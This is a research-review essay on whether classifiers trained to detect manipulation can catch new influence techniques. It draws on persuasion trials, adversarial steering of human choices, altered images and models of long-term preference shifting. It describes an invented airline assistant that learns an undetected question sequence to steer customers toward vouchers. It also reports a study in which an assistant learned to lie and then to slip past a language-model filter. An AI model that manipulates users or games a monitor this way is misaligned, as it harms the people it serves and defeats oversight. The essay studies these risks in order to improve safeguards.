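# Whether a Learned Concept of Manipulation Extends to New Influence Techniques

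## What a learned concept of manipulation is, and what counts as a new technique

People ask AI assistants for advice on money, health, travel and their private lives, and the companies that build these assistants try to keep them from manipulating users. One way is to train a second system, using human definitions and examples, to tell manipulation from acceptable influence. It is an open question whether the second system can still do this correctly for forms of influence that were not in its examples.

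Suppose an airline would rather give customers vouchers than refunds, so its developers train a chat assistant with a reward for every customer who accepts a voucher. To discourage manipulation, they add a classifier, fitted to several thousand labelled conversations, and cut the reward whenever it flags a reply as manipulative. At first the assistant invents deadlines and plays on customers' worries, but the classifier flags these replies and the assistant learns to stop. Later it settles on a series of short, friendly questions in a particular order, after which far more customers take the voucher. Every sentence is true, and none of them pressures, flatters or frightens the customer. Nobody at the company can explain why the sequence works. Nothing in the classifier's data resembles it, so the classifier gives it a low score and the assistant keeps earning a high reward.

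The case is invented, but parts of it have happened. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models an airline customer who had to choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund and who said that money was very tight. Without instructions from the airline, the model in their example recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When told to promote the voucher, it used the customer's tight budget as a reason to take the smaller sum, which is a crude and familiar tactic. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes a shift to something less visible. A small language model played a booking assistant and was trained on feedback from simulated users. The users gave it lower ratings for admitting that a booking had failed, and it learned to lie. When the researchers used a second language model to filter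 harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying and began steering users away from booking at all. Talking someone out of a purchase is hardly a new technique, and the users were simulated, so the experiment shows only that the assistant moved from behavior the second model caught to behavior it missed.

### Influence, persuasion, manipulation

Influence is anything that changes what someone believes, wants or does, and an influence technique is a repeatable way of doing this. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion uses incentives that a person cannot resist, such as a threat to bodily safety, and exploitation takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion shapes beliefs or actions in a way the person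 could, at least in theory, resist. It is rational when it relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative when it exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Deception is a special case of manipulation that plants false beliefs, but someone may also manipulate without deceiving, for example by playing on a friend's guilt.

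*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind study, builds on this scheme. Its working definition of manipulation is influencing someone's decisions "by deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". Rational persuasion has open goals and succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the person's own scrutiny. Coercion forcibly restricts a person's options, and nudging changes how those options are presented. The study also distinguishes process harm, which is damage to a person's reasoning that occurs even when the manipulation fails, from outcome harm, such as a bad investment. Philosophers dispute parts of this account, including whether manipulation has to be covert.

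The wording of the definition matters little for familiar cases, but it does matter for the airline's question sequence. If the questions work by tiring customers out, both definitions suggest manipulation, although "deliberately" is an awkward word for behaviour that training selected and nobody intended. If they work by reminding customers of a trip they really want to take, the sequence seems closer to ordinary help. A reader cannot tell from the transcript which is happening. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) uses a different definition, under which an AI system manipulates when it covertly steers a user towards an objective hidden from that user. By this definition, the assistant manipulates every customer who does not know that the voucher is its objective, regardless of how its questions affect their reasoning.

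Definitions this general need a list of specifics before anyone can use them to label examples. El-Sayed and colleagues provide one that covers six mechanisms of persuasion and the model features that contribute to each. They rank the mechanisms by how likely the persuasion process itself is to cause harm.

| Mechanism | Contributing features of the model | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Believable answers whatever the context, unmarked synthetic content, false identity, fake expertise | Higher |
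| Manipulative strategies | Social conformity pressure, stirring up fear or guilt, gaslighting (making people doubt their sense of reality), setting "us" against "them", scapegoating, threats, empty guarantees | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism (seeming human) | First-person talk, human names and roles, simulated feeling, tone of voice; in avatars and robots also appearance, gaze, facial expression, touch, gesture | Intermediate |
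| Trust and rapport | Politeness, shared interests, mirroring, flattery, sycophancy, talk of a relationship with the user | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Anchoring on a first figure, defaults, decoy options, framing as gain or loss, cherry-picking | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remembering the user, adapting to preferences, views, mood or psychological profile, using identifying data | Lower |

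El-Sayed and colleagues describe the list as a starting point and consider an exhaustive one infeasible. They drew the list from published research and workshops with academics, and kept only mechanisms that the current literature clearly links to persuasion. That rule is sensible for a review, but it excludes any mechanism that nobody has studied.

### How the concept gets into a system

A learned concept of manipulation is whatever a trained system uses to distinguish manipulative influence from acceptable influence. It doesn't have to match any written definition, because the system learns it from examples that several people have handled.

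*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes in unusual detail how its dialogues were selected and labelled. The researchers began with a taxonomy of 11 manipulation techniques and 5 vulnerabilities that a manipulator might target. They drew on 220,579 conversational exchanges from film scripts, most of them innocent, and used two filters to find those likely to contain manipulation. One filter searched for 175 key phrases typical of manipulative talk. The other was a small classifier trained on 1,378 dialogues that GPT-4 had flagged as manipulative, although the researchers agreed with GPT-4 on only 464 of these when they checked them by hand. After cleaning, 17 college students labelled 4,876 dialogues, with three students assigned to each. The students decided whether a dialogue contained manipulation and, if it did, picked techniques from the taxonomy.

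About 4,000 dialogues passed quality review. The students' agreement on the yes-or-no question was moderate, at 0.596 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which the researchers attributed to the subjectivity of the judgment. They then settled disagreements, either by majority vote or by keeping only the unanimous cases, and fitted models to the resulting labels, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. A fitted model will classify any text, including text very different from anything the students read.

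The filters matter more here than the agreement score. Students never see a dialogue that manipulates without a stock phrase and doesn't resemble GPT-4's picks. If they notice a technique outside the 11, they have no label for it. Filtering the dialogues and fixing the list of techniques save labour, but they also base the concept on manipulation that somebody had already recognised.

Developers can put a fitted classifier to two uses, which El-Sayed and colleagues describe. It can filter, blocking replies that score above a threshold. Or it can act as a reward model, a model trained on human judgments whose score steers the training of another system. In the airline case the training signal might be

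reward = r − λc

where r is the payment for a customer who takes the voucher, c is the classifier's score for manipulation and λ sets the size of the penalty. Where c is close to zero the penalty disappears, whatever the reply does to the customer. Developers can also skip the taxonomy and have people rate replies as better or worse, in which case the concept of manipulation is only implicit in the ratings. The amounts of data are modest. El-Sayed and colleagues put the usual range at 100 to 10,000 examples, and report that Jigsaw, a Google unit, has built classifiers of this sort for fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation.

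A second route requires no fitting, because developers give a general-purpose language model a written definition and ask it for a verdict. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation* (2025) uses a prompt with a one-sentence definition followed by the dialogue. It defines mental manipulation as the use of language to influence or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. Google DeepMind's judge uses eight more specific cues, which Akbulut and colleagues selected from the 2024 list: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning outsiders, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, conformity pressure, and false urgency or scarcity. They tested the judge against 5,401 annotations covering 499 model replies, and applied it only to conversations about public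 policy, where they had validated it. The airline's friendly questions contain none of the eight cues, so the judge could pass them even if they fully met the study's definition of manipulation.

In one comparison, detectors that Jiang and colleagues fitted to labelled examples identified replies exploiting a customer's vulnerability with 79% accuracy, while judges prompted with a written question averaged 62% at best. The labels came from two language models that were told which option the company wanted to sell, so the detectors mostly learned those models' concept of exploitation. Human annotators checked 300 of the 619,600 replies. Where the humans agreed with each other, the two models' consensus matched theirs in 96% of cases, so the labels are probably sound for this tactic.

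The remaining source is pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of human text. That text includes novels, sales manuals, court cases and accounts of bad marriages, and a model that predicts it well probably forms some internal representation of manipulation. A prompted judge relies on this representation. Researchers can also try to read it directly with a probe, a small classifier fitted to the model's internal activity. El-Sayed and colleagues note that such methods could in principle avoid the need for people to evaluate strongly manipulative text, but that attempts so far have serious limitations. A probe usually needs labelled examples to locate the representation, so it still depends on annotators.

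### Inside and outside the training data

The training distribution is the range of cases the examples came from and how often each kind occurs. The dialogues in *MentalManip* are between two people in a film. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) argues that films follow tropes and may not reflect everyday interaction, so it uses dialogues from reality shows, with several people speaking. The dataset in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation* has 5,000 instances from web videos, which include hesitations and interruptions. The last two datasets widen the distribution, but none of the three includes an airline's assistant talking to a customer. Such a conversation is out of distribution if the difference matters to the task, which is hard to know before testing.

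Predictions about new cases are usually called interpolation if the case lies between known examples and extrapolation if it lies beyond them. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) defines both terms exactly and adds a third, hyperpolation. Each example is a point xᵢ in a space whose dimensions are its measurable properties, and the definitions use weighted sums Σαᵢxᵢ whose weights add up to 1. If every weight must lie between 0 and 1, the sums fill the region between the examples, and a new case in that region calls for interpolation. If the weights can be any real numbers, the sums also reach past the examples in directions along which the examples already vary, and a new case there calls for extrapolation. A new case calls for hyperpolation if it lies off in a dimension along which the examples never varied.

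Suppose the labelled messages vary in how much pressure they apply and how far they stray from the truth, but all come from single conversations. Classifying a message with moderate pressure and a small lie requires interpolation. Classifying one with more pressure than any example requires extrapolation. Classifying influence that takes six months requires hyperpolation, because duration was fixed throughout the data. Ord observes that the simplest answer in this last case is to carry the old values over unchanged. A classifier that processes one reply at a time does this, so it gives a message the same score in the sixth month of an acquaintance as on the first day.

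A learner can sometimes work out a whole from one part of it. In Ord's example, a lamp throws a curved edge of light on a wall, and one can work out the whole cone of light from that curve because the cone is a simpler object. The hopeful view of learned concepts similarly requires human examples of manipulation to be a slice through something simple, such as the bypassing of a person's reason, which a learner could recover from the slice. If manipulation is a collection of separate social rules, there is no simple concept behind the examples to recover.

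Whether a new sample falls outside the region between the training samples predicts little about a model's error on it. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) argues that when data have many dimensions, as text does, new samples almost surely fall outside this region, and that a dataset would have to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions to prevent this. Models often handle such samples well, so it is more useful to ask in what respect a technique is new.

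### Five kinds of new technique

A novel technique is an influence technique absent from the examples and definitions from which a system learned its concept of manipulation. Even a centuries-old sales trick is novel to a classifier trained on film dialogues that don't include it, so novel techniques can arise without very capable AI. They can differ from the training examples and definitions in five ways, and one technique may differ in more than one of them.

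A new mix of known tactics is the kind of new technique closest to the training examples. An assistant might combine mild flattery, a real deadline and a high opening price, none of which would individually trigger a classifier. El-Sayed and colleagues expect such combinations and hope to learn how mechanisms build on each other or turn into new ones.

A familiar tactic can also appear in a new channel. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how companion chatbots reply when a user tries to say goodbye. Across five apps, 37.4% of the replies contained emotional manipulation, most often the suggestion that the user was leaving too soon; a sixth app produced none. People have long pressured guests to stay, but a collection of film dialogue or sales chat would contain few cases of a machine doing it.

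When a technique is new in its duration, each message may be harmless and the effect comes from the series. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that long interactions allow persuasion in small and sometimes unnoticeable steps. For this reason, Smith and colleagues built their warning interface to track tactics across a whole conversation. However, it only flags tactics from a fixed taxonomy of 17, and one conversation is short compared with a year of consulting an assistant every day.

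Much greater skill at a permitted method is harder to classify, since the definitions allow rational persuasion. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, compare superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult talking a child into something against the child's interest. The adult's advantage may come partly from greater knowledge and better reasoning. A child cannot seriously scrutinise the adult's evidence, and Akbulut and colleagues make scrutiny a condition of rational persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues address part of this problem by counting arguments in terms the listener cannot understand as manipulation in disguise. Arguments that the listener understands but could never check remain unclassified. There is some evidence for the comparison, since Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which models were more persuasive than political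 consultants and than people with an incentive to persuade.

The airline's question sequence may belong to the remaining kind, a new causal route into belief or choice. Such a technique works through a regularity in human psychology that no example used and perhaps no psychologist has described. Bengio and colleagues think superintelligent AI "could plausibly discover manipulation strategies quite unlike the ones we are prepared for". They note that people have some defences against manipulation by other people, but that those defences may not carry over to these strategies. They compare this to the board game Go, in which AI systems beat human players with strategies that even the best players had not envisaged.

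They offer no example of such a strategy in persuasion, and the analogy with Go is loose. A Go program can play itself millions of times and get an exact score at the end of each game. A system searching for ways to influence people needs their reactions, or a good simulation of them, and both are noisy. However, a widely used assistant has many conversations, and any measure of what customers choose afterwards, such as the share who take the voucher, provides a score to guide its search.

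## Influence that the familiar examples do not cover

The best evidence on influence outside the usual taxonomies comes from two kinds of experiment. In large persuasion trials, AI systems give people reasons, which is ordinary and permitted, and do it better than skilled humans. In laboratory tasks, researchers have a computer search for whatever shifts people's choices, and it finds methods that lists of manipulative tactics leave out.

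### More facts than a listener can check

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed each model to persuade the person to adopt a set position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared the final ratings with those of a control group.

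The researchers also randomly assigned the models different persuasion strategies, including storytelling, arguing from the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, a campaign method built on listening and personal exchange. The instruction to supply facts and evidence was the most effective. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral arguments and deep canvassing did worse than the bare instruction. Tailoring the argument to personal data, which many people worry about, added less than half a point on average.

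Persuasion rose by about 0.3 points for each additional checkable factual claim in a conversation. Across strategies, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but the comparison covered few strategies and the uncertainty interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. Across all conditions in the three experiments, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

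Accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but for a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the figure was 62% when the model was told to use information, against 78% under other instructions. The false claims seem to be a by-product of having to produce a lot of evidence quickly, and they don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate, it was no more persuasive, though this is a weak test because its share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, the researchers also found no sign that false claims added to persuasion once they had accounted for the total number of claims.

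Hackenburg and colleagues also ran a modest machine search for persuasive replies. They fitted a reward model to 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener. At each turn a chat model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For open-source models this raised persuasion by 2.3 points. It also added about one factual claim per conversation and lowered accuracy slightly. The search could have favoured flattery or fear if these had worked better, but it could only pick among replies that the chat model was already likely to write.

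*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments testing whether skilled people could persuade as well as AI. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The expert persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues that everyone argued about.

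| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift in attitude (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice; typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
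| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with access to the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI systems | An instruction to provide information | About 13 |

The AI systems also persuaded 48% of the people who initially disagreed with the position to support it, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders.

Most of this lead seems to come from speed and length. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it used about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take 1.7 points. Once the analysis accounted for the number of claims, it found no detectable difference in persuasiveness between humans and unrestricted AI.

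The last experiment measured behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a control conversation, and the canvassers by 7 pence.

A concept of manipulation learned from guilt-tripping, flattery and lies would probably not cover most of the political conversations. None of the eight cues that Google DeepMind's judge looks for concerns the number of claims in a message. A detector for lies could catch some false statements if it could check them. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so a model that replaced its false claims with true ones would probably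 persuade nearly as well, and the detector would find no lies.

The donation conversations are a less clear case. The researchers told the model only to explain what a gift would achieve, yet people rated it above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms in the survey, including emotional activation, anticipated regret and escalating requests for commitment. Some of these are close to guilt-tripping, and a detector might respond to them. The researchers point out that the ratings could also reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

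More direct evidence that familiar cues are an unreliable guide to influence comes from Akbulut and colleagues, who gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy. They told it to use manipulative cues in one version and not to deceive in the other. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies in the first version and 8.8% in the second, so a detector for these cues would have rated the first as far more manipulative. But the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on people's beliefs or actions. The cues did matter for some outcomes in the study's conversations about money and health, so they are not useless as a signal.

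Whether a flood of mostly true claims counts as manipulation depends partly on how it persuades people. The 2026 study suggests that long, rapid messages may leave people less time to think of objections, which would bypass their reasoning. The study also gives a reason to doubt this explanation, because attitudes that people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner, and the AI's effects did not fade faster than the human persuaders' effects.

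The effects faded a great deal in both studies. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When the 2026 team contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers by text. Outside a survey, few people may sit through a long political argument with a chatbot, and persuaders they already know and trust may do better than strangers.

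### An adversary trained on a model of human choice

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes a system that influences people only by controlling what happens after each of their choices, or what they see next. The system, which the researchers call an adversary, offers no arguments.

They began with records of people playing a simple game under ordinary conditions. To these they fitted a recurrent neural network, a kind of network that keeps a running summary of everything so far. After each round the network updates its summary xₜ from the previous summary, the player's last action and reward, and whatever is now on the screen. It then turns xₜ into a probability πₜ(a) for every action a that the player could take next. Fitting the network means minimising

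L = −Σ log πₜ(aₜ)

where aₜ is what the person really did and the sum runs over all rounds and players. The loss is small when the network gives high probability to people's actual choices.

The researchers then froze this network and used it as a stand-in for people. A second network, the adversary, played against the stand-in and learned by trial and error, earning a reward whenever it got closer to the researchers' goal. Such training takes hundreds of thousands of steps, far more than volunteers could provide. In two of the three games, the adversary could read the stand-in's running summary, so it could adapt to each player's history. When the adversary later played against real people, the stand-in tracked their choices to keep the summary up to date.

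In the simplest game, people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and a smiling or sad face showed whether they had won a cent. The adversary tried to make them prefer one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it could not pay more for the target. The researchers trained the stand-in on 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target 70% of the time, although the equal rewards might suggest 50%.

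In simulated games, the adversary first rewarded the target repeatedly until the player favoured that square. It then rewarded the target only occasionally, which was enough to maintain the preference and saved rewards for later. Meanwhile, it used up the other square's 25 rewards in rounds when the player was unlikely to choose that square and see them. If the player strayed, a short burst of rewards on the target brought them back. One simulated player tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try of the other square, so the adversary put a reward on the other square just after each such try.

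The next game tested self-control. People had to press the space bar when a common shape appeared and do nothing when a rare one did. The rare shape appeared in 10% of the 350 rounds. Here the adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and had no information about the individual player. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare shapes near the end, where people make more mistakes, but spread them out enough that players did not become alert to them.

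The last game involved trust. In each of ten rounds a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the final round. It earned significantly more from 209 people than random repayments did. The researchers trained another adversary to equalise the players' earnings, and with 155 people it narrowed the gap significantly, so the same method can serve a benign purpose.

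Some of these tactics are familiar. Many confidence tricks begin with building trust, and psychology textbooks have long described how occasional rewards keep a habit going. Hiding one option's rewards in the rounds when nobody will look is less familiar, though a shop could do something similar by offering an advertised discount only when few customers come. The adversary found all of these tactics itself by exploiting the model of human players, and they were specific to human choice. An adversary trained against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, steered that algorithm to the target 73% of the time but the model of human players only 58% of the time.

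*Attractor Inversion* (2026) uses much smaller networks, whose workings are easier to read, to re-examine how people behaved in these games. It concludes that the adversaries alter only particular parts of the choice process. In the game with the squares, the only part that shifted significantly was the response to going unrewarded. Researchers may therefore be able to describe a tactic that a machine has found, even if nobody had listed it beforehand.

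A concept learned from labelled conversations would have no text to classify here. The nearest entry in the taxonomy of El-Sayed and colleagues is altering the choice environment, which covers defaults, decoys and framing. A language model told the adversary's goal and method would probably classify the steering as manipulation. But the log of one player's game would contain only two squares with 25 rewards each and honest payment every time. To detect the steering, the model would need evidence that the timing of the rewards depended on what the player was about to do. That evidence would have to come from the adversary itself or from comparing many games.

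The experiments differ greatly from everyday persuasion. The stakes were a few cents, and the players had no prior opinion about squares and no reason to resist. The adversary also did worse against people than against the model that stood in for them, which it steered to the target 76% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge that this model learned from ordinary play and may predict badly in the unusual situations an adversary creates. This matters more in richer settings, because a search will tend to find the places where its model of people is wrong, and might then produce sequences that work only on the model.

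### Image changes that look like noise

Machine search has also found ways to influence people through the pixels of photographs. Tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier label an elephant as a clock. To find such changes, researchers repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the classifier's score for "clock", without changing any pixel by more than a small amount ε. People still see an elephant, perhaps with some noise, and many researchers had assumed that the changes did not affect human viewers at all.

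Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested this assumption by showing people two altered versions of the same photograph. For example, participants might see two versions of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and choose which looked more like a cat. They had unlimited time, and each of the three main experiments had about 390 participants. On average, they agreed with the classifier a few percentage points more often than chance. In the cat-or-truck design, even changing pixel values by at most 2 levels on a 0–255 scale had a reliable effect, with 52% of choices in the intended direction. A neural network not used to make the images made the intended choice 85.3% of the time.

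*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) raised a strong objection to earlier work on this question, arguing that agreement between people and classifiers is weak and depends on which options an experiment offers. For example, the classifier labeled one test picture, an orange curve, a volcano. People may well choose "volcano" too if no other option fits an orange curve, so the test added "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which fit about as well. Under controls like these, agreement was close to chance. But those pictures were artificial patterns that anyone could see, while Veerabadran and colleagues used natural photographs with much fainter changes. Their participants also gave different answers about the same pair of photographs depending on whether the question was about cats or trucks. A general sense that one picture looked odd would not produce that result.

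The effect is small, and forced choices between nearly identical pictures are unlike most of what people do with images. When people were asked what a picture showed, they made few errors. The researchers did not test whether pixel changes could make a politician look more trustworthy, and they call this an open question. A shift of two percentage points would be of little use to someone trying to influence one viewer, but it might matter to someone who shows the same picture to millions.

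A classifier trained on dialogue could not flag these images, and a model that reads images would probably just describe the omelette. Written law comes closer to covering them. Akbulut and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act prohibits "subliminal techniques" when they cause significant harm or are likely to. The phrase could include pixel changes of this kind, but a classifier would still need examples, or some other test, to recognise them.

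### New techniques, or old ones done better

Bengio and colleagues expect that very capable AI could find strategies unlike anything people are prepared for. A sceptic can reply that humans have been influencing each other for thousands of years and have probably found most of what works. On this view, AI will add speed, patience and a large supply of facts, but the techniques will be familiar. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite theories that there are hard psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded. If so, even a very thorough search would soon stop finding large effects.

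Most of the results so far favour the sceptic. The AI systems that beat world-champion debaters did so by making more factual claims, and the search that used a reward model to find persuasive replies also produced replies with more factual claims. The self-interested adversary in the trust game rediscovered the confidence trick. The effects are smallest where the technique looks least familiar, as with the altered photographs.

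However, these experiments gave new techniques little chance to appear. In the 2026 study's trials on political attitudes, every AI persuader had instructions to provide information, so the trials measured how well the models carried out a known strategy. The reward model in the 2025 study chose among 12 to 20 conventional replies at a time. The adversary in the game with the squares had four moves in each round: it could reward either square, both or neither. It still found a way to hide rewards, and a system that can write anything to anyone has vastly more moves. The failure to find strange techniques in narrow searches is therefore only weak evidence that wider searches would find none.

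Even if the sceptic is right about psychology, an old technique that is missing from a classifier's examples is still new to that classifier. Developers can in principle remedy this by listing old techniques and collecting examples of them in advance, which they cannot do for a technique that nobody has discovered.

Researchers could test the views by measuring how much influence known tactics leave unexplained. The 2026 study did this for factual claims. After adjusting for the number of claims, it found a remaining difference of about one point between humans and unrestricted AI, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same analysis would be more informative for a system trained directly on belief change, with no instructions about strategy. The sceptic's view would gain support if that system's lead disappeared once researchers accounted for every tactic in the taxonomies.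 If a large lead remained, the system would be using something the taxonomies lack.

Researchers could also rewrite a successful conversation to remove all the known tactics and test it on new people. The comparison of the two Gemini versions is a rough form of this test, since one used far fewer manipulative cues with no measurable loss of influence on policy questions. This isn't evidence of new techniques, because ordinary one-sided argument could explain the remaining effect, so a proper test would have to remove one-sided argument too.

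Another test is whether experts can explain and copy what the machine does. The coached debaters could see what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness did not rise significantly. They did match the AI once it had to write at human speed, which suggests that they lacked time rather than a secret technique. The case for new techniques would be much stronger if experts could reproduce an effect only by copying the machine's messages word for word, and could not predict which changes would eliminate the effect.

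All of these tests need transcripts of real conversations and a measure of how far each one changed someone's mind. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the 2026 study, does not share such transcripts with third parties, partly because anyone who had them could use them to train more persuasive models. Developers would need the same data to train a detector to recognize these techniques.

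## Belief shaping spread over long periods

The persuasion trials measured the effect of a single conversation on a person. Someone who consults an assistant every day has hundreds of conversations with it, and a small influence in each could change a belief more than any one argument would.

### Two hundred small shifts

Suppose a user asks an assistant about the news once a day, and a planned nuclear power station keeps coming up. The assistant tends to mention a benefit before a drawback, or to pick the more favourable of two fair comparisons. Each exchange raises the user's support for the plant by 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A reviewer who reads any one exchange finds an accurate, polite answer and approves it. If the shifts add up, 200 exchanges would raise the user's support by 40 points, enough to move it from 30 (opposed) to 70 (in favour). For comparison, *Just the Facts*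 (2026) found that single dialogues in which an AI argued against a conspiracy theory lowered belief in it by about 9 to 10 points.

Testing each exchange on people would hardly help. If the change in people's ratings of the plant between two readings had a standard deviation of 10 points, a trial would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 points.

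However, the shifts may not add up. If each exchange were equally likely to push support up or down, the typical total would be only 0.2 × √200, or about 3 points. The shifts also have to last. If a fraction ρ of the accumulated shift survives from one exchange to the next, the total is

0.2 × (1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ¹⁹⁹) = 0.2 × (1 − ρ²⁰⁰) / (1 − ρ)

In the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, roughly 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the effect fades steadily, ρ is about 0.97 for daily exchanges, and the total levels off below 7 points. If the same 200 exchanges took place within two weeks, about 33 points would remain at the end. Changes to some beliefs may also fade more slowly than changes to political attitudes. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), people who had discussed a misconception with an AI still held it less strongly two months later than people who had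 a neutral chat.

A classifier that processes one reply at a time gives all 200 exchanges a score near zero. Adding up the scores doesn't help, because an assistant with no slant would produce a similar total. Lowering the threshold would flag many ordinary answers. Developers could have the classifier process the whole history instead, but they would need long labelled histories to train it. *HRGuard* (2026), a benchmark on manipulative relationships, draws on scenarios with repeated contact and persistent memory, but each of its 1,000 dialogues has only five turns. Even a complete history would not show what the user would have believed without the assistant.

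### Whose preferences count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes that missing comparison part of a formal model. The model starts from a Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that learns from rewards. This has states s, actions a, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state s′, and a reward R(s, a, s′) for each step. The paper adds θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate things. The transition rule becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change the person as well as the world. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same step can get a low reward under the person's original cognitive state and a high one under their changed state.

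In this model, a system influences someone if the probabilities of the sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … differ from what they would be if the system did nothing. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the system has an incentive to influence someone if every policy that maximises its objective does so. For the news assistant, θ includes the user's support for the plant, and the influence is the gap between 70 and the level that support would have reached if the assistant had done nothing. Neither definition implies that the influence is bad. To judge that, someone has to choose which θ to use in evaluating each step.

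In the main example, a system can either expose Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Exposure turns him into a believer, and leaving him alone turns him back. Bob initially values exposure at −100, but as a believer he values it at +100. Suppose that he values being left alone at 0 in both states, and that the system acts twice.

| The system's two actions | Judged by Bob's views before | Judged by his views at each step | Judged by his views after |
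|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone, leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave alone, expose | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| Expose, leave alone | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Expose, expose | −200 | 0 | +200 |

Judged by the views Bob holds afterwards, converting him is better, because he no longer holds the views that would make him object. If each step is judged by the views he holds at that step, converting him ties with leaving him alone over two steps, but a third step brings the total for conversion to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that a system that plans far enough ahead will change a person if it can do so reliably, the change is irreversible, and the person's average reward per step is higher afterwards than anything achievable without the change. Planning less far ahead doesn't prevent every kind of harmful influence. Clickbait, for example, brings reward immediately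 and reduces trust only later.

Judging by Bob's earlier views seems safest only because he starts out as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, a system following this standard should keep him one and win him back if he drifts away. Asking him again about his preferences might not help, since a believer would ask for more of the same. Acting on people's initial preferences can even move them away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that maximises his initial preferences encourages him to write poetry and keeps him writing even though he is unhappy.

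Carroll and colleagues examine five further standards:

- Using the preferences that the person would have developed without the system gives up any improvement the system might bring, and it can still push the reluctant poet into poetry.
- Satisfying the person at each step while forbidding all influence leaves inaction as the only option in most of their examples.
- Looking only one step ahead still permits clickbait.
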